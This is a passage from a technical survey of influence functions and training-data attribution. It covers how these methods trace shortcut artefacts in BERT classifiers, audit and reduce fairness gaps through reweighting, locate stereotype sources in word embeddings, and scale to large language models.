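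The removal test used several training seeds, but Han and colleagues do not report doing the same for the curve. Models trained on the same data can differ greatly in how much they use the shortcut. McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 BERT models that differed only in the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training examples. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, but their accuracy on HANS pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "the doctor" and "the lawyer", ranged from 0% to 66%. An average value of *a* from one model may therefore not apply to another.

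### More direct tests

An artefact in the training data can have little effect on a model's predictions, as with one of the horse classifiers. *UNMASK* (2026) therefore first looks for artefacts in the data, then tests which ones the model exploits. This requires changing something and checking whether the predictions change.

Han and Tsvetkov improved on the curve by controlling for the label. They trained BERT to distinguish short texts from long ones, and put an irrelevant token at the start of each text. Most short texts (for example, 90%) began with token A, and most long ones with token B. For a long query beginning with B, they compared the influence of long training texts beginning with B and long training texts beginning with A. Both groups have the same label as the query, so the token should make no difference to their influence. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average score was 0.15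 higher for texts that began with the same token as the query, a statistically significant difference. The same comparison would work for word overlap, without a squared term hiding the direction of the effect.

They then used the difference in influence between the two groups as a training signal, alternating ordinary training with steps that shrink the difference. In controlled tests, this method reduced reliance on the irrelevant feature better than adversarial training, a standard alternative. Someone must still identify the feature beforehand.

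*FastIF* tested whether training examples that support the right answer on HANS can correct the model's errors. It took small batches of HANS pairs, found the most supportive MNLI examples, and trained the model a little more on those. This raised average accuracy on HANS by more than 5.8 points, about 2.5 points more than training on the HANS pairs themselves, so the influence scores contained useful information about these pairs. On the HANS pairs that test word overlap in its most general form, however, the loss fell but accuracy did not improve.

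McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen changed the training data without using influence scores. They added 30,000 new pairs built from the HANS templates to MNLI and retrained BERT, which then did very well on HANS. This is the most direct evidence that the shortcut came largely from the training data, since the same network could learn to avoid it. In a follow-up, they left some templates out of the added data. The remaining passive examples all had premises that did not entail the hypothesis, and BERT's accuracy on passives that did entail it fell from 100% to 0%. BERT had apparently learned that a passive premise never entails the hypothesis.

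## Finding artefacts that nobody had named

Han and colleagues could measure the effect of word overlap because other researchers had already identified it. Someone who doesn't know what a model relies on has only a ranked list of training examples and must guess what the examples have in common.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues developed training-feature attribution to narrow down what an artefact might be. It ranks the training examples for a query, scores the words in the highest-ranked ones, and then looks for recurring words.

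### Scoring the words inside a training example

A language model represents each word as a vector. The gradient of an influence score with respect to that vector measures how much the score would change if the vector changed slightly. Pezeshkpour and colleagues averaged the entries of this gradient to get one number per word. Koh and Liang used the same kind of derivative to trace the influence of the hospital records of four children to the feature that marks a patient as a child.

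The spam filter shows how a score can divide among words. In logistic regression, one factor of the influence score is x_qᵀ H⁻¹ x, which is a sum with one term for each word k in the training email:

x_qᵀ H⁻¹ x = Σₖ xₖ (H⁻¹ x_q)ₖ.

Suppose the query and the training email both contain the common word "free" and the rare word "sesterces", and H⁻¹ is diagonal, with entries of 0.1 for "free" and 5 for "sesterces". The sum is 5.1, of which "sesterces" contributes 5. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) works through a similar case in ridge regression, where the method recovers both the right training example and the right feature. A neural network has no such exact breakdown. The gradient describes only tiny changes to a word's vector, and the changed vector usually doesn't correspond to any real word.

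An investigator can display the word scores as a heatmap over the most influential examples, which may reveal patterns such as word overlap. To find single words, Pezeshkpour and colleagues take the top-scoring word from each of the most supporting and most opposing examples and count which words appear most often. Instead of scoring words with gradients, an investigator can also train a small classifier to tell the most influential examples from the least influential ones by their words alone. The words with the largest weights are then the suspected artefacts.

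Their full procedure has four steps:

1. Assemble a validation set, either an ordinary one or a small set of deliberately difficult examples.
2. For each example in it, find the influential training examples and the important words, in the example itself or in the training data.
3. Count the words that recur across the validation set, or read the heatmaps for patterns that no single word captures.
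4. Edit the validation examples to remove or change the suspected artefact, and check whether the model's predictions change.

The last step is necessary because a word can recur in influential examples without affecting any prediction.

As in their work on HANS, Pezeshkpour and colleagues used only BERT's last layer. They ranked training examples by relative influence or by how close the examples' internal representations were to the query's, so their results don't test ordinary influence scores.

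### Ratings in film reviews

Their first case was the ratings, such as "8/10", in some IMDB film reviews. They trained BERT on 5,000 reviews and tested it on 100 that all contained a rating. The model was clearly using the ratings. Deleting the rating changed the prediction for 9% of the test reviews, subtracting it from 10 changed the prediction for 34%, and replacing it with the most misleading value (1 in a favourable review, 10 in an unfavourable one) changed the prediction for 38%.

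They then checked how often each method put a number from 1 to 10 among its top five words for a test review.

| Method | Rating in the top five |
|---|---|
| Random words | 1.7% |
| Relative influence alone | 0% |
| Gradients on the test review | 64% |
| Integrated gradients on the test review | 78% |
| Relative influence with gradients | 98% |
| Relative influence with integrated gradients | 78% |
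| Relative influence with the word classifier | 48% |
| Similarity with gradients | 84% |
| Similarity with integrated gradients | 53% |
| Similarity with the word classifier | 99% |

Integrated gradients is a form of feature attribution that adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

The 0% score is harsh on relative influence, which ranks reviews rather than words. To get five words from it, the researchers treated every word in an influential review as equally important, so common words presumably filled the top places. A person reading the same reviews might well have noticed the ratings.

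Results for the combined methods range from 48% to 99%, and someone looking for an unknown artefact would have no obvious way to choose among them. Similarity with the word classifier did as well as the best influence-based method, so influence was not essential. On HANS, similarity did much better, with the top highlighted word appearing in both sentences of the training pair in 72% to 81% of cases, compared with 38% to 40% for relative influence.

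Counting which words occur with which label, without a model, also ranked a number among the top five words. Such a count can give reason to suspect that the model relied on the ratings, but only the edited reviews showed that it did.

### Abusive tweets and yes-or-no questions

The ratings were a known artefact. Pezeshkpour and colleagues next looked for unknown artefacts in a collection of 25,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic. When they read the influential training tweets, they could see that correctly and incorrectly classified tweets had different influential examples, but they couldn't identify anything wrong with the data.

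Feature attribution on the misclassified tweets gave the full stop, "you", "@", "the", the colon and "&". The combined method gave "@", "white", "trash", "!", "you" and "is". The researchers left words from a hate-speech lexicon out of both lists because those are legitimate signs of abuse. They then masked each listed word or symbol in the tweets that contained it and counted how often the predicted label changed.

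| Masked word or symbol | Found by | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| white | combined method | 33.3% |
| you | both | 13.6% |
| the | feature attribution | 12.7% |
| is | combined method | 12.5% |
| full stop | feature attribution | 12.1% |
| colon | feature attribution | 11.1% |
| @ | both | 10.5% |
| ! | combined method | 7.6% |
| & | feature attribution | 7.1% |
| trash | combined method | 5.0% |

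Masking a random token changed only 1.8% of predictions, so both methods found words that affected the model's predictions. The combined method's advantage depends on "white". Its six words changed 13.8% of predictions on average, against 11.2% for feature attribution, but without "white" its average falls to 9.8%. It's debatable whether "white" is an artefact here, since "white trash" is an insult and a good classifier should respond to it. People have to judge whether the model should use a word, because the masking test shows only that it does.

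The last case was BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. This time the influential examples were enough to suggest a pattern. For the misclassified question "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?", the most influential training question was "Is that basil the same as sweet basil?" Other misclassified questions also had influential examples with matching wording. For half of the test questions containing "same", the word classifier gave that word one of its ten largest weights.

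Pezeshkpour and colleagues then rewrote every test question of the form "Is X the same as Y?" in two ways. Asking whether X and Y are the same should change no answers, but it changed 10% of them. When the question asked whether X is different from Y, every answer should have reversed, but only 23% did. The researchers conclude that the model may be using the question's structure in a way that doesn't follow its meaning. The changed answers in the first test show some dependence on wording. The second result is more ambiguous, because a model that mostly ignored the question and answered from the passage would also keep its answer. The researchers acknowledge that this case doesn't quite fit their definition of an artefact, because the question form doesn't correlate with either answer.

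### Nine students and two hundred participants

In these cases the people who designed the method also searched for the artefacts. To see whether others could use it, Pezeshkpour and colleagues recruited nine graduate students who had experience with similar models. The researchers planted artefacts in IMDB reviews so that certain words predicted the label in the training data but not in the test data. One version inserted neutral adjectives such as "cinematic" and "mysterious" into favourable reviews. Another replaced the names in favourable reviews with common first names, and a third left male pronouns only in favourable reviews and female pronouns only in unfavourable ones.

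Each student did three tasks, each with a different explanation method and a different kind of artefact, paired at random. For each task they saw explanations for ten misclassified reviews and had to name the artefacts and the label that went with them. They could also type in their own text and see what the model predicted.

| Explanation | Artefacts identified | Model calls | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
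| Influential examples (relative influence) | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Feature attribution (integrated gradients) | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Both (relative influence with gradients) | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Most students gave up early when they had only influential examples. That result is probably real, since nine people would average 3.7% if one found a third of the words and the rest found none. The gap between 31.6% and 47.0% is much less certain. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 35 points, the standard error of the difference would be about 16 points, as large as the gap. With so few people, the random pairing could also have given one method more of the easier artefacts. And the students knew they were looking for individual words, which suits a method that highlights words.

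A larger study, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), gave less encouraging results. The researchers asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some classifiers relied on a planted signal, such as a text tag, a stripe or a blurred background. The researchers warned participants in half the conditions about possible signals and did not warn the others.

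Participants who had no warning and saw only the predictions gave both sound and faulty classifiers a median rating of 4. With influential training examples, the median was 3 for both. The examples made people more cautious about both kinds of classifier but didn't help them recognise the faulty ones. The median for a faulty classifier fell to 2 only when participants received both the warning and an explanation based on TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user specifies. Adebayo and colleagues did not test a method that highlights features inside the training examples, so their result doesn't contradict the students' 47.0%. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may work for unknown signals after all, and proposes a measure for comparing them.

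### Highlighting regions of training images

A single pixel means much less than a single word, so it was unclear whether the approach would also work on photographs. Bacha and George first tried ordinary influence functions, but the training images ranked most influential were often outliers. They switched to the cosine similarity between the gradients of the training and test images, which ignores the gradients' lengths. Relative influence reduces to this measure when the damping is so large that the curvature no longer matters. The gradient of the cosine similarity with respect to the training image's pixels gives a heatmap, which they smooth by averaging over slightly noisy copies of the image.

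To test the heatmaps, they kept only the highest-scoring pixels of a training image and replaced the rest with the dataset's average. They then trained a small CIFAR-10 network on the altered image for one step and measured the loss on the test image. Over 1,000 pairs of images, keeping the top 20% of pixels lowered the loss by 0.078 on average, while keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.083. The advantage was no longer statistically significant when they kept 70%. One training step is a much weaker test than retraining, but it shows that the heatmaps pick out pixels that matter to the test image.

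Their best demonstration uses a classifier of sheep and cows. They added a red square to the corner of training images of sheep and left the test images alone, and the network then often mistook sheep for cows. Grad-CAM, a common feature attribution method, highlighted the animal in a misclassified test image and couldn't have highlighted the red square, which wasn't there. The most influential training images showed sheep with the square, and the heatmaps on those images highlighted the square. This is the clearest case for looking inside training examples, because the error was caused by the absence of an artefact from the test image.

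Bacha and George also varied the share of dog images with a coloured patch from 0% to 100%. As the network came to rely on the patch, more of the highest-scoring pixels fell inside it. All these shortcuts were planted and easy to see. A blur or a slight change of colour would be harder to recognise in a heatmap.

Similar work has begun on language models. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) updates a model in opposite directions and scores each token of a training text by how much its probability differs between the two versions. For a query about style, the highlighted tokens tended to be first-person narration, though the evidence so far consists of examples.

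### Where the revealing queries come from

All these methods need queries on which the artefact affects the prediction. Every IMDB test review contained a rating, and the sheep classifier failed because its test images lacked the red square. A validation set collected in the same way as the training data may not reveal the artefact, because the model can get the right answers for the wrong reason, as the horse classifier did. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the need for a good validation set the biggest caveat to their approach, and building one the hardest part.

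If the validation set contains the relevant errors, influence scores can help sort them. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, group test examples that the same training data influenced in similar ways. They approximate the inverse Hessian so that each example gets a short vector, typically of 100 numbers, and the dot product of two vectors gives the influence of one example on the other. A standard clustering algorithm then groups the test examples, and the investigator looks at the training examples that most strongly push the model away from the right answers in each group.

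In an ImageNet test set of 5,000 photographs, this method produced 25 groups with low accuracy. One group mixed vine snakes with analogue clocks. The training images that most opposed the right answers all contained a clock hand, which looks somewhat like a thin snake. In a set of news stories, the model wrongly classified a whole group of 45 business stories as world news, perhaps because they named countries. The researchers inferred these explanations from the groups and did not check them by editing the inputs. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues note that the user still has to work out which feature is responsible, and that the method can't find a kind of error that is missing from the validation set.

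*UNMASK* avoids this requirement by starting from the training data instead of influence scores. A language model reads batches of training examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short program that returns true or false for any text. *UNMASK* keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in statistical tests, including tests on held-out data. Another model then edits texts to remove each pattern while preserving their meaning, and a drop in the classifier's confidence shows that it was using the pattern.

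On MNLI, the editing step confirmed that BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and that RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, relied on six. One pattern pairs "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. The odds of its associated label were ten times higher when the pattern was present, but neither model relied on it. In two sentiment datasets, none of the 13 patterns tested had a significant effect. Correlations in the data can therefore be misleading without the editing step. However, the approach can find only patterns that fit in a short program, which excludes many differences of topic and style, and an edit that removes a pattern may change other things too.

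### Training a model away from an artefact

Once an investigator has identified an artefact, the same scores can help to remove its effect. Influence tuning, the method that Han and Tsvetkov built on their comparison of short and long texts, alternates ordinary training with steps that reduce an extra loss. For a query and two small groups of training examples with its label, this loss is

J = (average influence of the same-artefact examples − average influence of the different-artefact examples)².

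Because influence already depends on gradients, reducing J requires second derivatives. Embedding tuning is a version that takes less compute. It replaces influence with the similarity of the model's internal representations, so it requires only first derivatives.

One of the two tests used the text-length task, with test texts in which the irrelevant first token matched the label only half the time. The other task was to decide whether a sentence's main verb ends in "-ing", and the position of "the" and "a" indicated the correct answer in 99.7% of the training data. The table gives accuracy on test data, averaged over five runs.

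| Training method | Text length | Verb form |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.00% | 75.33% |
| Adversarial training | 78.44% | 83.41% |
| Influence tuning | 80.48% | 88.23% |
| Embedding tuning | 82.20% | 87.45% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning without the artefact | 84.96% | not tested |

Adversarial training penalises a model if a second classifier can detect the artefact from the model's internal representations. On the text-length task, influence tuning recovered half the accuracy lost to the artefact, and embedding tuning recovered about 70%. The average difference in influence fell from 0.093 to 0.035, compared with 0.019 for a model trained without the artefact. The difference dropped almost to zero after each round of influence tuning but rose again during ordinary training, so the model kept partly relearning the shortcut.

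Both new methods were significantly better than ordinary fine-tuning. The reported significance tests don't compare them with adversarial training, so their lead over it is less certain.

Influence tuning also needs someone to label which examples have the artefact. When Han and Tsvetkov provided these labels for only 5% of the training data, influence tuning reached 78.24% on text length and 81.74% on verb form, better than ordinary fine-tuning but slightly below adversarial training with all the labels. These averages leave out runs that failed to learn the training data, which could be up to two of the five in some settings.

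## Unfairness and stereotypes in classifiers and word embeddings

Influence tuning weakens a model's reliance on a feature that someone has already labelled. When the feature is a person's sex or race, people usually object to a gap between groups, such as a model approving more loans for men than for women. No single prediction shows that gap, so an auditor has no query to trace. Researchers have therefore replaced the query's loss with a measure of bias over many people or, for language, many words.

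### From one prediction to a gap

The query enters the influence formula only through the gradient of its loss, so any quantity G(θ) that changes smoothly with the parameters can take the place of that loss. The predicted change in G after removing a training example z is

(1/n) ∇G(θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ\*).

If G is a gap between two groups, removing an example with a negative score should narrow the gap, and removing one with a positive score should widen it.

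Sattigeri, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife*, apply this to demographic parity. They can't use the gap in approval rates itself, because a tiny change in the parameters leaves almost every yes-or-no decision as it was, and the gradient is then zero. They use the model's predicted probabilities p instead:

G(θ) = |average of p over group A − average of p over group B|.

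If group A has the higher average p, the gradient of G is the average gradient of p over group A minus the average over group B. A program still solves for only one vector, H⁻¹∇G, so tracing a gap across thousands of people takes little more work than tracing one prediction.

Another common measure is equal opportunity, which requires the same true positive rate in both groups. A loan model meets it by approving the same share of the people who would repay in each group. *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence* (Li and Liu, 2022) replaces the gap in true positive rates with the difference in average loss between the people who would repay in each group. This difference can shrink without changing any decision, so a study has to measure the gap in true positive rates after retraining.

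### A lender and two districts

Suppose the only input to a lender's model is whether an applicant lives in the north or the south of a city. The model has one parameter θ per district, the predicted probability of repayment, and the loss is ½(θ − y)², where y is 1 for a repaid loan and 0 for a default. In the training data, eight of ten people in the north repaid and five of ten in the south, so the model predicts 0.8 for the north and 0.5 for the south.

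The auditor measures the gap on a separate validation set, in which three-quarters of group A live in the north and three-quarters of group B in the south. The average prediction is 0.725 for group A and 0.575 for group B, a gap of 0.15. In general the gap is 0.5 times the difference between the two parameters, so its gradient is 0.5 for the north and −0.5 for the south. Each district supplies half the training data, so the Hessian has 0.5 on its diagonal and the inverse has 2. For a southerner who defaulted, the training gradient is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, and the score is

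(1/20) × (−0.5) × 2 × 0.5 = −0.025.

| Record removed | Predicted change in the gap | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| South, defaulted | −0.025 | −0.028 |
| South, repaid | +0.025 | +0.028 |
| North, repaid | −0.010 | −0.011 |
| North, defaulted | +0.040 | +0.044 |

The calculation did not use the group membership of anyone in the training data, so an auditor needs to know it only for the people in the validation set.

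Every record here could be accurate, yet 13 of the 20 have negative scores. Deleting the records of southern defaulters would make the south look safer than it is. Deleting the records of northerners who repaid would narrow the gap by lowering predictions in the north, without raising anyone's.

The scores also become unreliable when added together. The scores of the five southern defaulters sum to −0.125, so the predicted gap after deleting all five is 0.025. In fact, the model would then predict repayment in the south with probability 1, and group B would be ahead by 0.10.

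### Which newspaper articles carry a stereotype?

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, applied the idea to word embeddings, in which words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. Their measure was the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan and colleagues had introduced in 2017. One version compares eight science words, such as "physics" and "astronomy", with eight arts words, such as "poetry" and "dance". For each of these words c, it computes

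g(c) = average similarity of c to eight male words − average similarity of c to eight female words,

where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The result of the test is

(average g of the science words − average g of the arts words) / standard deviation of g over all 16 words.

A positive value means the science words are closer than the arts words to "he" and "brother", relative to "she" and "sister". With eight words in each set, the value can't exceed about 1.94. For embeddings trained on 1.4 million New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007, the value averaged 1.14.

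The embedding method, GloVe, counts how often each pair of words appears close together and fits the vectors to those counts. Removing an article lowers some of the counts, so the training examples (one row of counts per word) change slightly instead of disappearing. Brunet and colleagues therefore used the version of the influence formula for altered examples, which subtracts the old example's gradient from the new one's. To avoid a Hessian with about 86 million rows, they treated all the parameters except the main word vectors as fixed, which leaves a separate 200-by-200 matrix for each word. For every article, they estimated how removing it would change the vectors of the test words it contained, then recalculated WEAT.

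Retraining could not check the score of a single typical article, because WEAT varies far more between training runs than one such article can change it. Brunet and colleagues instead removed sets of 100 to 10,000 articles with the most extreme scores in either direction, and trained five new embeddings for each set. They did the same with smaller sets from Simple English Wikipedia, and with a second WEAT that compares musical instruments and weapons. The squared correlation between predicted and actual bias was at least 0.985 for each combination of corpus and test. That is excellent for ranking sets of articles, but each figure comes from ten sets chosen for their large effects and can't confirm the score of any one article.

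Removing the 1,000 articles that most increased the bias, 0.07% of the collection, reversed the association between science and men. Removing 10,000 random articles made no significant difference.

### A source of bias or a fragile measure?

Many of the 50 most influential articles have effects that make sense to a reader. "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky" lowered the bias, while obituaries of male astronomers and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, almost all of them men, raised it. Other effects are puzzling, such as that of an events guide that increased the bias even though it mentioned an astronomy evening held by a women's science group.

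Brunet and colleagues noticed that a large share of these articles were about astronomy or contained the word "hers". "Astronomy" and "hers" are the rarest words in their respective sets. The logarithm of a test word's frequency was closely related to how far the removals shifted its relative position (r² = 0.828). As with "sesterces" in the spam filter, a few documents can move a rare word a long way. WEAT weights every word in a set equally, however rare, and Brunet and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate the result through the rare words.

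Some evidence suggests that the articles affect more than one measurement of bias. When Brunet and colleagues removed the 10,000 most bias-increasing articles and trained word2vec, a different embedding method, its WEAT score fell from 1.35 to 0.11. The embeddings still solved analogies about as well as before. A second bias measure, which projects words onto an axis running from male to female, also changed in the expected direction. But both bias measures used the same science, arts and gender words as the ranking. Testing science words not used in the ranking, such as "biology" or "geology", would show whether the stereotype had weakened in general.

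WEAT measures the net effect of many articles, some of which raise the measured bias while others lower it, so the other 99.93% of the newspaper could still have contained the stereotype despite the reversal. In the Wikipedia corpus, removing 300 documents (about 1%) lowered the measured bias by 187%, while removing a different 300 raised it by 84%. Because small sets of documents can change the measure greatly in either direction, it is hard to call any of them the origin of the bias. Ranking documents by influence score still worked much better than a simpler ranking by word counts. Removing the top ten Wikipedia documents lowered the bias by 40% with influence scores and by 4% with counts.

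### Changing the weights of training examples

Li and Liu use the scores to repair a classifier. They look for the smallest reduction in the training examples' weights that should close the gap without making the model worse. Let wᵢ be the share of example i's weight that they take away, so that wᵢ = 1 deletes it. Let Fᵢ and Uᵢ be the predicted effects of deleting it on the gap G and on the total validation loss. They then

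minimise Σ wᵢ, subject to Σ wᵢFᵢ = −G, Σ wᵢUᵢ ≤ 0 and 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1,

and retrain with the new weights. This is a linear program, a standard kind of problem that existing software solves quickly.

Li and Liu prove that, under fairly mild conditions, some reduction in the training examples' weights can lower the estimated gap without raising the estimated loss. The gradients of the gap and the loss must not lie along the same line, so that some change to the parameters improves one without harming the other. The training examples must also be varied enough to produce that change. The proof applies to the straight-line estimate on the validation set, so the retrained model may still behave differently, as the lender's did after five records were removed. To compensate, Li and Liu add two constants to the constraints and tune them on the validation set.

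How much accuracy a classifier loses when it is made fairer depends on the fairness measure. In Adult, a set of 45,222 US census records, 31% of men and 11% of women are labelled as earning more than $50,000 a year. A perfect classifier would have no gap in equal opportunity but a demographic parity gap of 20 percentage points, so a classifier with no parity gap must make some errors.

Li and Liu tested their method on Adult, COMPAS (criminal records, with race as the group attribute), German Credit and a dataset about crime in US communities. Their graphs show that in most cases the gap narrowed while accuracy stayed level or rose slightly. In a few cases accuracy fell a little.

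Wang, Wu and He (2024) found a larger loss of accuracy when they used Li and Liu's method as a baseline. Their own method, *FairIF*, chooses weights that should equalise the true positive and true negative rates across groups on a validation set. It can raise or lower weights, and a penalty keeps the changes small. The next table gives accuracy and the odds gap, the average of the gaps in those two rates.

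| Dataset | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: FairIF | Accuracy: Li and Liu | Odds gap: ordinary | Odds gap: FairIF | Odds gap: Li and Liu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 69.8% | 69.0% | 68.8% | 0.302 | 0.170 | 0.269 |
| German Credit | 75.5% | 74.7% | 72.0% | 0.083 | 0.017 | 0.056 |
| COMPAS | 68.1% | 67.5% | 67.3% | 0.183 | 0.156 | 0.164 |
| FairFace | 86.7% | 86.6% | not tested | 0.072 | 0.005 | not tested |
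| CelebA | 95.4% | 95.4% | not tested | 0.249 | 0.122 | not tested |

Li and Liu's method would have taken too much computation on FairFace and CelebA, which are sets of face photographs. FairIF narrowed the odds gap on all five datasets and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. Wang, Wu and He say that FairIF improves on earlier work because it needs group labels only on the validation set, but this is also true of Li and Liu's algorithm.

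Some of these figures may be unreliable. German Credit has only 1,000 people, and Li and Liu's experiment used 200 of them as the test set. If 140 of those were good risks, with 60 in one age group and 80 in the other, a gap in true positive rates would have a standard error of about 0.06, which is larger than several of the differences between methods. The ordinary model's accuracy on Adult is also suspiciously low.

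In a later comparison in *IFFair* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), ordinary logistic regression reached 82.6% accuracy on Adult. The comparison included a baseline called CostFree, whose description matches Li and Liu's method. CostFree lost between 0.3 and 2.5 percentage points of accuracy on four datasets when it targeted demographic parity, and at most 0.3 points when it targeted the false positive rate. This supports a narrower version of the claim in Li and Liu's title: fairness can be achieved with almost no loss of accuracy for measures that allow for different base rates, but demographic parity usually lowers accuracy.

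*IFFair* compares each training example's total influence on the loss in the two groups, and lowers the weight of examples that favour the privileged group. With a small neural network, the demographic parity gap on COMPAS fell from 0.160 to 0.084, and accuracy fell from 62.0% to 61.7%. On Adult, the gap fell only from 0.193 to 0.173. A much simpler method, which weights people by how rare their combination of group and label is, reduced the COMPAS gap further, to 0.037, but accuracy fell to 59.2%. Influence scores seem to help mainly by limiting the loss of accuracy. Unlike the two earlier methods, *IFFair* requires knowing the group of every person in the training data.

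Sattigeri and colleagues add the predicted parameter changes for the most harmful examples directly to the trained model instead of retraining it, and stop when the gap on the validation set no longer shrinks. On Adult, the parity gap on test data fell from 0.18 to 0.01. They also adjusted a BERT classifier of toxic comments, where the unprivileged group consisted of comments that annotators had marked with the attribute "Muslim". The parity gap fell from 0.246 to 0.011. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on toxic and harmless comments) fell from 58.4% to 57.1%, but it was already close to the 50% that guessing would score.

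Reweighting leaves the records intact, which can matter for legal reasons. But Caton and Haas (2020), in their survey *Fairness in Machine Learning*, caution that it can make a classifier less stable and that it changes the data's composition in a way that is harder for others to see.

### Replacing an example instead of removing it

Deletion is an odd remedy for many kinds of bias. If a bank wrongly recorded a customer as a defaulter, the natural question is how the model would have turned out with the right label. Yao and Liu (2023), in *On the Cause of Unfairness*, therefore estimate the effect of replacing a training example z with an altered version z′. The predicted change in the gap is

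(1/n) ∇G(θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ (∇L(z, θ\*) − ∇L(z′, θ\*)).

They alter the label, a feature or the group attribute. Changing a label is simple. In the lending example, recording a southern defaulter as having repaid changes the gap by −0.05, twice the predicted effect of deleting the record.

Changing the group attribute is harder, because editing that field in the record has no effect if the model never sees it. To estimate what a similar applicant from the other group would look like, Yao and Liu train a generative network to convert the features of one group into realistic features of the other while changing them as little as possible. The original model then labels the converted record. Suppose the network turns the southern defaulter into a northerner, whom the lender's model labels as likely to repay. The predicted change in the gap is −0.015, smaller than for deletion. Changing a feature works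 similarly, with a network that converts, for example, photographs of young faces into old ones.

Yao and Liu stress that this is not causal inference. The generative network learns how the groups differ in the data, not what would have happened to a particular person. Taking the new label from the original model is another weakness, because that model is the one suspected of unfairness.

They replaced the highest-scoring examples in a synthetic dataset and in Adult, COMPAS and CelebA, then retrained. All three fairness measures they used improved significantly. On COMPAS, the trade-off between fairness and accuracy was comparable to that of an established method that adds fairness constraints during training.

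Changing labels worked very well on the three real datasets but not on the synthetic one, which had clean labels. When Yao and Liu added label errors to the synthetic data, changing labels became more effective. This suggests that wrong labels contribute to the unfairness in the real datasets. Yao and Liu also flipped labels in Adult with a probability that depended on the person's group, a kind of planted bias that Jørgensen and colleagues did not test. The highest-scoring records contained far more of the flipped labels than a random selection did.

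The size of the effect alone is weaker evidence of mislabelling. Li and Liu suspect that the examples they downweight are mislabelled, and they found that flipping labels changed the equal opportunity loss more than reweighting did. But this would also happen if the labels were correct. In logistic regression, deleting an example shifts the total training gradient by (1 − p)x, where p is the probability the model assigns to the recorded label, while flipping the label shifts it by x. Flipping is always the larger change, and the difference is greatest for labels to which the model already assigns a high probability.

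### When the validation labels are biased too

Equal opportunity and the odds gap compare the model with recorded labels, so any labelling bias in the validation set biases them too. In the earlier loan example, the records wrongly list ten of the 50 reliable borrowers in group B as defaulters. If the validation data contains the same kind of error, the measured gap is zero although the true gap is 20 percentage points, and there is no measured gap for influence scores to attribute to training examples.

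Demographic parity ignores the validation labels. Here it would show a gap of 50 approvals in group A against 40 in group B, but it would show the same gap if ten fewer people in group B really would have repaid. The auditor needs some trustworthy labels to tell these cases apart, and it is more feasible to collect them for a small validation set than to relabel all the training data.

A small validation set makes the measured gap between groups noisy. If it contains 50 people in each of two groups who would repay, and the true positive rate is near 80%, the measured gap has a standard error of eight percentage points, so an optimiser that closes it may be fitting noise. The auditor must also know each person's group, which privacy rules can make hard to collect, and can't use the scores to detect unfairness towards a group that nobody recorded.

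Even with perfect labels and group records, a large influence score shows only that an example affects the fairness measure. Wang and colleagues found that FairIF had raised the weights of photographs of blond men in CelebA and lowered those of blond women. Nothing was wrong with the pictures of blond women, which were just more common in the data. As with the word "white" in the abusive tweets, someone has to check a record against what happened to tell whether it is false or unjust.

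## Influence scores for large language models

Brunet and colleagues could trace a stereotype to newspaper articles because their word embeddings needed only a 200-by-200 matrix for each word. A large language model has billions of parameters that all interact. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next token from up to several trillion tokens of text. The query is usually a prompt with the model's reply, and the loss counts only the reply's tokens.

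The usual way of computing influence scores is impractical for large language models. LiSSA has to be rerun for every query, and the calculation then needs the gradient of every training text. Roger Grosse, Juhan Bae and colleagues point out in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that computing those gradients for a whole corpus costs as much as pretraining, which already cost millions of dollars in 2023. A simple implementation would repeat that computation for each query.

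Saving the gradients isn't practical either. For a model with eight billion parameters, the gradient for each passage has eight billion entries. At four bytes per entry, the gradients for the 365 million passages of C4, a public collection of web text, would take up nearly 12 million terabytes. Methods for large language models therefore simplify the Hessian, compress the gradients or score only part of the data, and most do more than one of these.

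### Comparing gradients without a Hessian

The simplest option, called gradient similarity, replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves the dot product of the two gradients, ∇L(q, θ)ᵀ∇L(z, θ). A gradient descent step on z with learning rate η moves the parameters by −η∇L(z, θ), so it lowers the query's loss by roughly η times the dot product.

TracIn, which did well at finding wrong labels in CIFAR-10, adds up this quantity over training. In the ideal form that Pruthi and colleagues define, the score of z is the total fall in the query's loss over the steps that used z. If every step uses one example, the scores of all the training examples add up to the total fall in the query's loss from the start of training to the end. In practice, TracIn approximates these scores from saved checkpoints.

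TracIn measures something different from leave-one-out retraining. If the data contains two copies of a text, deleting one and retraining may change almost nothing, but TracIn scores each copy by the training steps that used it.

Gradient similarity leaves out the Hessian, so it counts every direction in the parameters equally. In the spam filter, it would give "free" and "sesterces" the same weight, whereas the inverse Hessian gave "sesterces" 50 times the weight of "free". Grosse and colleagues compared rankings with and without this curvature correction in a language model with 810 million parameters. The top texts by gradient similarity had no noticeable relationship to the query, while the top texts with the correction clearly shared words with it.

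### Building the Hessian from two small matrices

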